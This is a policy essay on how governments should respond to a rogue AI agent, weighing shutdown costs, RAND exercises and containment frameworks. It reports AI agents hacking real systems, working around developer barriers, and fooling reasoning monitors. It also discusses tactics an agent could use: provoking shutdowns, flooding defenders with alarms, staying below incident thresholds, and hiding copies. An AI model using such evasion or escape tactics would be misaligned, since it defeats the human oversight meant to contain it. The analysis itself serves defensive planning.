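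In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

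The two organisations that Anthropic reached before its first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, so they had spent nothing on responding. To provoke a costly response, an agent has to make itself visible, which also makes it easier to stop.

The second detail comes from one of the worst cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. An AI system's words can therefore influence an automated defender, but here they would have led it to underreact.

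### Why provocation might suit an agent

Human groups tend to lose members when they attack often, whereas software can run as many copies as its computing power allows. In July, new agents that found the message board quickly joined the attack, and over 90 percent of the agents already active on the board took part. But OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so the incident does not show that a rogue agent could obtain that many copies on its own.

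Uncertainty about an agent's limits could also last a long time. American officials feared in 2001 that thousands of al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and it took years to establish that they were not. On 29 July, reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether its agents might have hacked more systems. "There could be, yeah," he said, according to Forlini. OpenAI owned the computers and had billions of log entries to search. A defender facing an agent from an unknown source would have much less evidence, so it could reasonably spend more.

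Defenders who follow fixed rules are easier to predict. Under OpenAI's new procedures, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Both rules are sensible after what happened in July. But if a team can clear only two alarms in half an hour, anyone could stop a training run by triggering three convincing alarms at once. Nobody has reported an agent doing this.

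### Why it might backfire

An agent that sets off such an alarm will often be part of the run that is stopped. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and shut down related models. If the research model had been trying to provoke a response, it would have lost far more than OpenAI did. Several of the guerrilla groups that succeeded in provoking governments ended similarly.

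A rogue agent also needs chips to run on. At the prices the experts used for OpenAI's investigation, $10 million buys 2 million to 7.5 million GPU hours, enough to run roughly 230 to 860 chips for a year. A rogue agent would probably have to pay more than OpenAI does. The chips need electricity and data centres, so an agent that frightened a government into closing data centres might lose the ones it runs on, whereas al-Qaeda did not depend on American airports in the same way.

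A noisy attack can help defenders even when it adds to their work. Red Sky Alliance reports that the agents at Hugging Face repeated steps that had already succeeded, filled logs with incoherent text and left behind keys to files they had encrypted. This complicated the cleanup but made some of the investigation easier. The postmortem also recommends planting fake credentials, which current models have trouble telling from real ones, so that defenders can waste an agent's time with little effort. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists more general advantages, including that defenders outnumber attackers and decide how their own networks are built. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, but defenders would still have these general advantages.

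Alarm can also unite opponents. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an open letter that brought leading AI companies and some of their harshest critics partly onto the same side. American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). To divide its opponents, an agent would have to deceive them about who had attacked, because an attack that everyone blames on a rogue AI gives them a common enemy.

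Defenders can use AI to make each investigation cheaper. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to a model it could run itself. Cheaper checking doesn't always lower total spending, though, because defenders may check more. Anthropic used AI reviewers to search 481 million transcripts, and would probably have searched far fewer without them.

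### How much leverage would an agent need?

If an agent can spend *B* a year and wants to cost a country a share *s* of its yearly output *Y*, it needs

leverage = *sY* / *B*

American output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so to reach a target of 1 percent the agent has to cause losses of about $300 billion. With a budget of $10 million, it needs leverage of about 30,000. The table shows what $10 million a year would achieve at the same leverage as in some earlier cases.

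| Case | Leverage | Yearly loss for $10 million | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet war in Afghanistan | at most 12 | $0.12 billion | 0.0004% |
| German airport drones, 2025 | 520–1,380 | $5–14 billion | 0.02–0.05% |
| IRA bombs in the City of London | 35,000 | $350 billion | 1.2% |
| September 11, with a year of al-Qaeda's running costs | 270,000 | $2.7 trillion | 9% |
| September 11, cost of the plot only | 16.4 million | $164 trillion | 550% |

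The bottom row is impossible, since nobody can make a country lose five times what it produces. The leverage from one attack can't simply be multiplied, because a second attack would not have started the same wars and programmes again from nothing. The City of London figure is less extreme, but it would require roughly 600 bombs a year, compared with the IRA's actual rate of about one. That is the number $10 million would have bought at the assumed price of £10,000 each.

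Cyberattacks are easier to repeat. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain about $2.5 billion, so an agent would need 120 attacks of that size every year to reach $300 billion, with about $83,000 to spend on each. It might be able to make that many attempts, but companies would improve their backups and separate their factory systems long before 100 attacks had succeeded. At $7 million each, it would take about 43,000 investigations like OpenAI's to reach the same total, though that figure excludes the cost of rebuilding and of pausing training.

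Even a loss of 1 percent would not exhaust the United States, which spent a larger share on its response to September 11 for two decades. Draining money therefore looks like the least promising of the four aims. Tying up 200 investigators for two weeks would cost the defender only 1/150,000 of $300 billion, but it could be more useful to an agent trying to avoid being caught.

A shutdown to contain an agent could cost 1 percent of annual American output without hundreds of attacks. The economy produces that much, roughly $300 billion, in less than four days, so stopping a tenth of it for about five weeks would be enough. The agent would need to cause enough alarm only once, but it would also need somewhere to keep running during the shutdown.

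## Could the response to a rogue AI do more harm than the AI?

No government has yet had to decide whether to shut down part of its economy to stop an AI agent. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had officials and analysts rehearse the decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting that spring.

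Each run lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts. The groups ranged from one made up entirely of officials to one with a single official and 11 analysts.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

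### What the players wanted to do

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. An AI agent that wanted to divide its opponents could exploit this, though the exercises did not test that possibility.

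Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might have infected. In the second turn, they all wanted to strike back at the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. But they did not know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown.

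If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the 26 deaths come to $260 million, which the American economy produces in about four and a half minutes. The direct damage was larger, because the attack also caused disruption that nobody priced. Even so, a broad shutdown could quickly cost more than the attack that prompted it. It would not be an overreaction if it prevented something worse, but the players could not judge this because they had no estimate of the shutdown's cost or of the harm it might prevent.

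A small role-play can reveal questions that a crisis team would ask and could not answer, but it cannot show how often real officials would choose a drastic measure, because the players did not have to live with the result. RAND also adjusted the scenario between runs, and no group faced the same attack without the fear of another, so the only evidence that this fear pushed players towards aggression is what they said about themselves. Many participants thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, but this is weak evidence about real agents because RAND had written the agents' rapid spread into the scenario.

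### Nuclear explosions to damage electronics

Michael Vermeer, who worked on the exercises, has looked more closely at drastic measures. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking through how they would work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper published that November, he examined three measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an agent that had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

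The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. Longer wires pick up more energy, but a pulse that strong would put 500 volts across even a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy the small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse, however. Windowless metal walls cut it to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks that without setting off a warhead, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

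The option would also take many warheads, because each one produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and a bigger bomb hardly increases that area. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each.

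The pulses would do the defender enormous harm. They might damage power grids more than well-shielded computers, so a data centre could keep running on its generators while the homes around it had no electricity. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If the authorities know where the agent is running, they would probably do better to cut the power there.

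### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no off switch, but Vermeer considers three ways to disable most of it. One uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks probably belong to companies outside the United States, and a capable agent might find routes through smaller networks.

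Another target is the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. That makes the system the easiest target to shut down. Most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. After that, most people would lose access to almost everything online, but an agent that had stored the numerical addresses it needed might be barely affected.

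The third way is to disconnect equipment. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work, and cutting those too would be nearly impossible.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories.

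### Sending AI against the rogue

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI, in two forms that nobody has built. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves between machines and use up the computing power the rogue agent needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue and delete it. Both would have to break into computers, as the rogue does.

Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might lose to a rogue without such limits, but one independent enough to win might itself escape control. Defenders would have a big advantage because they could give their hunters whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal its computing power. The vermin could do more harm to bystanders because they would tie up computers that hospitals and banks also need. A built-in off switch would make the vermin easier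 to clean up afterwards, but the rogue might find and use it.

Something similar happened on a small scale, without AI, in August 2003. Someone released Welchia, a self-copying program that removed another, called Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both exploited. Welchia did what its author apparently wanted, but it produced so much traffic that it clogged the networks it was repairing, including one that belonged to the US Navy.

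Vermeer suggests combining the options, with hunters first, then an internet shutdown to limit the rogue's spread, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. But a shutdown might cut the hunters off from the people directing them, and a nuclear pulse could damage the data centres the hunters run on.

### Who would recover faster?

Vermeer writes that before using the nuclear option, people would have to know that it would hurt the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than it would hurt humanity's ability to keep responding. He applies this test only to nuclear explosions, but it applies equally to the other measures.

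Suppose an agent makes 120 new copies of itself a day and defenders remove 100. The defenders are slowly losing, so they consider shutting down the internet. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Copies made per day | Copies removed per day | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Shutdown, neither side prepared | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Shutdown, only the agent prepared | 60 | 20 | +40 |
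| Shutdown, both sides prepared | 60 | 70 | −10 |

If neither side has prepared, the shutdown works, but removing 1,000 copies at a net rate of eight a day would take 125 days. If only the agent has prepared, the shutdown halves its copying but cuts the defenders' removals by four-fifths, so the number of copies grows twice as fast as before.

Vermeer mentions that an agent might help itself survive by restoring itself from backups, using robots shielded against a pulse, or sending messages through systems it already controls. An agent that had made such preparations could have a reason to provoke a shutdown. Vermeer does not discuss provocation; this is an inference from his point about survival and from what human groups have done.

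The agent might also be able to wait longer than its opponents. A copy stored on a disk needs no food, medicine or wages, while people in a large city would soon run short of all three if deliveries and payments stopped. Governments would therefore be under great pressure to reconnect their networks before they had found every copy, and the agent might need only one remaining copy to start again.

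But waiting has disadvantages for an agent too. Copies that cannot reach each other cannot coordinate, steal money or rent more computing power. Running copies still depend on people for power and repairs, and defenders could use the time to close the security holes that let the agent spread. The agents in the 2026 break-ins ran on computers that their developers could switch off, so they were far from this position.

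If an internet shutdown fails, a government may be tempted to try something harsher. In September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely in the country, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) calls this an unusually direct admission. Hakami may have been making a case against Starlink, and his government was trying to control its own citizens rather than an AI. Even so, a rogue agent that got around an internet shutdown could push its opponents towards cutting the electricity.

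### What national internet shutdowns cost

Iran's government kept the country offline for 88 days this year, until late May, according to Amjadi (2026), *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. An earlier shutdown in January cost the economy $37.4 million a day, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*. At that rate, 88 days would cost about $3.3 billion. Iran was at war for much of that time, so it would be difficult to separate the cost of the shutdown from that of the war.

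The January estimate comes from Top10VPN, a website that reviews services for getting around internet blocks. Its report *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion worldwide that year. The total includes slowed connections and social media blocks as well as full blackouts.

These figures come from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, an online calculator whose makers describe its results as "rough estimates". One of its methods, from the Brookings Institution, starts with the size of a country's digital economy, adjusts for how long the shutdown lasts and how much of the country it covers, and adds an allowance for knock-on losses. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) warn in *Net Loss* that this approach may overestimate the damage, because it is unclear whether it allows for other things that reduce output at the same time. Governments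 often cut the internet during riots and wars, which themselves hurt business.

Tagat and his co-authors tried to solve this with statistics from 92 countries. They first predicted when shutdowns would happen, using factors such as past shutdowns, unrest and elections, and then measured how economic output changed with the predicted shutdowns. The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for open access, uses a version of this method in its own calculator. Its worked example is a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021:

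loss = 0.00085 × $27.9 billion of output per day × 10 days × 0.35 = $83 million

The 0.00085 is the estimated effect of the shutdown on output. The 0.35 is the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional rather than blocks on particular services. There seems to be no good reason for that share to reduce the cost of a shutdown that is assumed to be total.

According to Media Rights Agenda's *Economic Impact of Internet Disruptions, by GNI*, an older Deloitte study, funded by Facebook, grouped countries by how connected they were. It estimated that a highly connected country loses $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people during an internet disruption. The estimates are easier to compare per person.

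| Estimate | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|
| India, total shutdown, 2021 | $0.006 |
| Uganda, January 2026 | $0.08 |
| Iran, January 2026 | $0.41 |
| Deloitte, highly connected country | $2.36 |
| Tagat and co-authors, average | $86.58 |

Some of this spread is real, since people in richer and more connected countries have more to lose. But the last figure cannot be right as a measure of lost output. Average income in the countries with shutdowns was about $7,500 a year, or $21 a day, so each person would have lost more than four times what they earned. The first figure, which comes from a closely related method, is about 14,000 times smaller.

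Annual totals differ almost as much. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page put the worldwide loss over the twelve months to early 2026 at about $83 million, less than 0.5% of Top10VPN's total for 2025. The page counts fewer shutdowns, but that explains only part of the gap.

These figures don't extrapolate well to a worldwide shutdown. Countries that cut the internet have an average income about a third that of countries that don't, and far fewer broadband connections. Many shutdowns are also local. In India they often cover only a few districts (Internet Society, 2026), so a firm in an affected district can still deal with banks and customers elsewhere. In a global shutdown, those banks and customers would be offline too.

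Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose at least 1.9 percent of its daily output during an internet shutdown, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the same loss worldwide would be about $6 billion a day, or $550 billion over 88 days. If a global shutdown instead stopped a third of all output, 88 days would cost nearly $10 trillion. The one-third figure is invented, but a world without electronic payments or working supply chains could easily lose far more than 1.9 percent.

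### When a very costly response would be right

Even a $10 trillion shutdown could be reasonable if an agent threatened to kill everyone. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, a tenth of the value used for each death in Los Angeles. Everyone's death would then be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the shutdown would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that loss by more than one in 800. Vermeer also accepts that extreme measures could make sense against an existential threat, if they would work.

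That condition matters more than the price. With so much at stake, almost any measure that might work passes the break-even test, so an agent that could fake an existential threat might get governments to pay for every such measure. But high stakes do not justify a measure that fails Vermeer's test. In the table, a shutdown that only the agent has prepared for makes a catastrophe more likely, so the case against the shutdown grows stronger as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

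The opposite mistake is to wait too long. If an agent starts with 100 copies and the number doubles every day, a week's delay leaves 12,800 to find and remove. At $1 million each, the cost rises from $100 million to $12.8 billion, and by then removal may no longer be possible. Acting on the first day risks a false alarm, but even isolating one company's computers for a week would probably cost much less than $12.8 billion. OpenAI made a small version of the mistake of waiting in June 2026, when it let a suspicious test continue.

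Officials may be more inclined to wait with a rogue AI than with terrorism. Voters rarely notice a wasteful scanner, but everybody would notice an internet shutdown within minutes, and an official who ordered one because of a false alarm would probably lose their job. The political pressure that leads governments to overspend on guards and scanners could therefore make them hesitate over the one measure that has to come early. A rogue AI might encourage that hesitation by hiding how far it had spread, or by helping to persuade people that a shutdown would be an overreaction.

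## How can a defender avoid both overspending and doing too little?

Officials responding to an attack can spend far too much or leave the country exposed, and one formula covers both mistakes. Let *r* be the cost of a response, *L* the loss from a further attack, and *p*(*r*) the chance of that attack once the response is in place. The best response is the one that makes

total expected cost = *r* + *p*(*r*)*L*

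as small as possible. In practice this means adding protection for as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The break-even test checks whether a single measure is worth its price, while this rule also compares it with cheaper and more expensive alternatives, including doing nothing.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of another attack over the coming year. The two losses below are Mueller and Stewart's figures for a car bomb and a nuclear bomb in New York, and the other numbers are invented.

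| | Small bombing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a further attack | $100 million | $5 trillion |
| Chance without the programme | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance with the programme | 10% | 0.05% |
| Expected cost without the programme | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Expected cost with the programme | $1.01 billion | $3.5 billion |

The programme wastes $990 million against the bombing but saves $1.5 billion against the catastrophe, even though it lowers the chance of that attack by only 0.05 percentage points.

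Some responses also raise *p*, for example when repression helps a group recruit or when an internet shutdown fails Vermeer's test. A smaller response is then both cheaper and safer.

### What it is worth to find out

Officials rarely know which of the two threats in the table they face. If they think the two are equally likely, they should buy the programme, because the expected total cost is about $2.26 billion with it and $2.51 billion without it. If they could find out which threat they faced, they would buy the programme only against the catastrophe, and the expected total cost would fall to $1.76 billion. An investigation that settled the question would therefore be worth almost $500 million.

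Extra protection would be unlikely to do as much good for the same money. If the investigation cost $100 million, $100 million of extra protection would have to cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.05 percent to about 0.03 percent to match it, which would require it to be four times as effective per dollar as the first billion.

With these numbers, the programme is worth buying if the chance of facing the catastrophe exceeds about 40 percent. An attacker who wants the defender to waste $1 billion has to push the official's estimate above that figure, while one planning a catastrophe has to keep it below, and both can do so without changing the actual danger.

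Officials can also be wrong without anyone deceiving them. Fortune (2026) reports that on 10 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration considered explosives the most dangerous threat to airliners. Jane Garvey, who ran the agency, told the 9/11 Commission that imagining attacks was easy and that the difficulty was "how best to allocate finite resources in an environment of uncertainty". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes something similar in a RAND exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

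Investigating takes time, but if the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the year, a week's delay loses only about 2 percent of the programme's benefit. A week could be far too long against an agent whose copies double every day, so defenders would have to isolate the affected machines while they investigated.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency

Governments can save some of that time by agreeing beforehand what would count as an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded. Without clear triggers agreed beforehand, the players spent time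 debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, and nobody had assessed how exposed the country's infrastructure was.

The exercises had no comparison group with agreed triggers, so they cannot show that triggers lead to better decisions. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities as FlowGPT, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem, so a plan built around that pressure would have been out of date within the hour.

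Several organisations have since tried to define levels of danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five, starting with normal operation at Level 0. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit either level neatly, because it began in a controlled test and ended in another company's production systems. China has gone further than most countries in writing procedures. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee drafted an emergency guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025.

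Estimating the cost of drastic measures at the same time would help, because the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had to decide on such measures without knowing how much they would cost.

### Staying below the line

An adversary can use a published threshold to work out how much damage it can do without triggering a response. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents together. An agent that did $900 million of damage every month would cause $10.8 billion a year without crossing the threshold.

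No government would ignore losses that large, whatever its statutes said. Evasion is more plausible with smaller losses, where each incident looks routine. Gomez and colleagues mention that Grok, an AI chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual fake images an hour at its peak. None of those images would count as an emergency on its own. Their work is about harm that officials overlook by accident, so the idea that an agent might stay below a threshold on purpose is an inference from it.

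One paper proposes eight criteria for deciding how to respond to AI incidents and tests them on ten cases. Five qualified for international coordination and two for a lower-level alert. The other three, including an alleged terrorist plot involving ricin, qualified for neither. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents with an identifiable cause.

Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a cause, as European rules require of financial firms. They also suggest treating a few events as emergencies before anyone is hurt, as countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. For ongoing harm, they suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud.

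An adversary that knew these rules could vary its methods so that its attacks seemed unrelated, or increase them slowly enough that each month looked like the last. Random checks are harder to evade. If investigators closely examined a random one in five incidents below the threshold, an adversary that caused twelve would have a 7 percent chance of escaping every check. The investigators would still have to recognise the incidents they examined as attacks.

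### Nineteen years of taking off shoes

Emergency measures also need a way to end. On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid, a British man, tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The initial response was modest. According to a timeline from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), regulators ordered random shoe inspections the next day. Airports also began asking passengers to take off their shoes voluntarily.

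TSA's *All Shoes Must Be Screened* dates the compulsory rule to 10 August 2006, when the aviation threat level rose to orange. British police announced arrests that day over a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives in drinks bottles, so the shoe rule became compulsory because of a plot that did not involve shoes. From 2013, travellers who paid to join PreCheck, a vetting programme, could keep their shoes on, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). Everyone else had to remove theirs until 8 July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt.

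The rule was not necessarily wasteful just because it lasted a long time. If it delayed 600 million passengers a year by 20 seconds each, and their time was worth $30 an hour, the delays would have cost $100 million a year. At $5 billion per lost airliner, the rule was worth keeping if it prevented at least one loss every fifty years. These figures are guesses and leave out staff and equipment, but an agency with real data could have done the calculation properly.

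Experts still disagree about the benefit. In Rahmanan (2026), *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier lists shoe removal among measures that make no one safer. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, replies that deterrence is hard to measure. He points out that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening. In 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, so screening was not the only change.

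The government may have dropped the shoes-off rule as carelessly as it had kept it. The Department of Homeland Security said that better technology had made the rule unnecessary. Its inspector general then had investigators try to smuggle simulated weapons past screeners. They found that many body scanners could not reliably detect threats in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The department defended its decision, citing its own risk assessments and more than 1,000 covert tests. But it had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded in April 2026 that TSA bring the rule back.

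An expiry date would have forced officials to justify the rule, but legislators can easily fall into renewing a law out of habit, as they did with Britain's "temporary" terrorism act. Expiry dates have worked a little better in the United States. Congress put them on some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and renewed those powers several times. An approaching deadline in 2015 helped force a vote that ended the government's bulk collection of phone records, and three of the powers lapsed in 2020.

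The best expiry rule would make renewal depend on published evidence and require officials to test any replacement before the old measure ends. An attacker who knows the expiry date could wait for it, or make a threat just before the vote to get an expensive measure renewed. Legislators could limit the damage from such a threat by extending the measure briefly, such as for three months, while they find out whether the threat is real.

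### Steps that officials can undo

When officials are unsure what they face, a reversible response means they lose only a few hours or days if the alarm is false. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

A halt that everyone can see coming may also make things worse. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes whenever its main index fell 5 percent and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of the bad news that week, but the two limits were close enough together that investors could reasonably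 fear a closure.

Defenders can reverse a step too early as well, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing in July 2026.

Reversible steps such as shutdowns cost less when the rest of the system can keep running. In March 2019 criminals encrypted computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company disconnected its plants from one another and ran many of them by hand, using printed orders and help from retired employees who remembered the old methods. Some factories slowed badly, but the smelters mostly kept producing, and the attack cost the company about $70 million in the first half of the year. Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage cost Britain far more, but preparation can explain only part of the difference because the attacks and industries were different.

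*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader case for this kind of resilience. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure spreads before anyone has time to respond. AI agents could make such systems faster and more closely connected. Jackson therefore thinks countries should judge AI by the benefits left after subtracting losses from accidents, and that a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake an early leader. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios, so his argument is a reason to plan for accidents rather than a forecast. Spare capacity also costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Insurance can spread the losses that remain, as Britain's pool did after the City bombings.

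### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Most writing on rogue AI is about preventing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework published in May, covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. It considers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it sorts responses by severity and by whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

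| Class | Scale of the response | For accidents | For adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with international help |
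| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Some accidents involve groups of AI agents interacting too quickly for people to follow. Gruetzemacher would use circuit-breakers for these, which work automatically and reset quickly, like a stock-market halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They suit accidents because the danger usually stops once the systems are disconnected from each other.

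Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher prefers to respond to one with deliberate, escalating steps. Each higher step needs authorisation from more senior officials, and it stays in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they lifted it sooner, an agent could hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when the networks came back. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm would be disastrous, but he allows exceptions, such as when an agent has already stopped people from carrying out the response themselves.

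This division is sensible, but someone has to decide which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. The July break-in shows how difficult that decision could be. Hundreds of agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which looks like one of his accidents, but they also worked around OpenAI's barriers, which is how he expects an adversary to behave. A circuit-breaker with a quick reset would have been the wrong tool, even though the agents were apparently only trying to get a better score.

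He also suggests choosing a class of containment only when the damage that triggers it is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. If officials count only damage that has already happened, they will act too late against a growing threat. If an agent has done $1 billion of harm and the total doubles every week, it would take nine weeks for the harm to justify a $500 billion shutdown. The decision rule instead compares the cost of the shutdown with the future loss it would prevent, which could exceed $500 billion from the start. Gruetzemacher comes closer to this when he writes that the threat must exceed the cost of a Class 2 shutdown.

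His most useful proposal is to make containment less harmful before anyone needs it. He prioritizes food, medicine and power because losing them would do the most harm in a long shutdown. If preparation cut the cost of a shutdown from $500 billion to $50 billion, leaders could justify ordering one for a tenth of the reduction in risk, and an agent trying to provoke one would gain a tenth as much. The saving could disappear if cheaper shutdowns led leaders to use them ten times as often. Even then, the preparation would help people through storms, blackouts and ordinary cyberattacks.

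Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter an AI system from trying to take control, because a threat to shut down infrastructure is more believable when people can survive the shutdown. This deterrence works only on an agent that weighs its chances in advance and wants to avoid a shutdown. It would not deter an agent whose aim was to cause one.

### What RAND proposed in 2025

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, is strongest on the steps that Gruetzemacher leaves out. It recommends that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect loss of control, and that governments share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. It suggests that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents, and it calls for protection for employees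 who raise concerns. It also recommends that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them.

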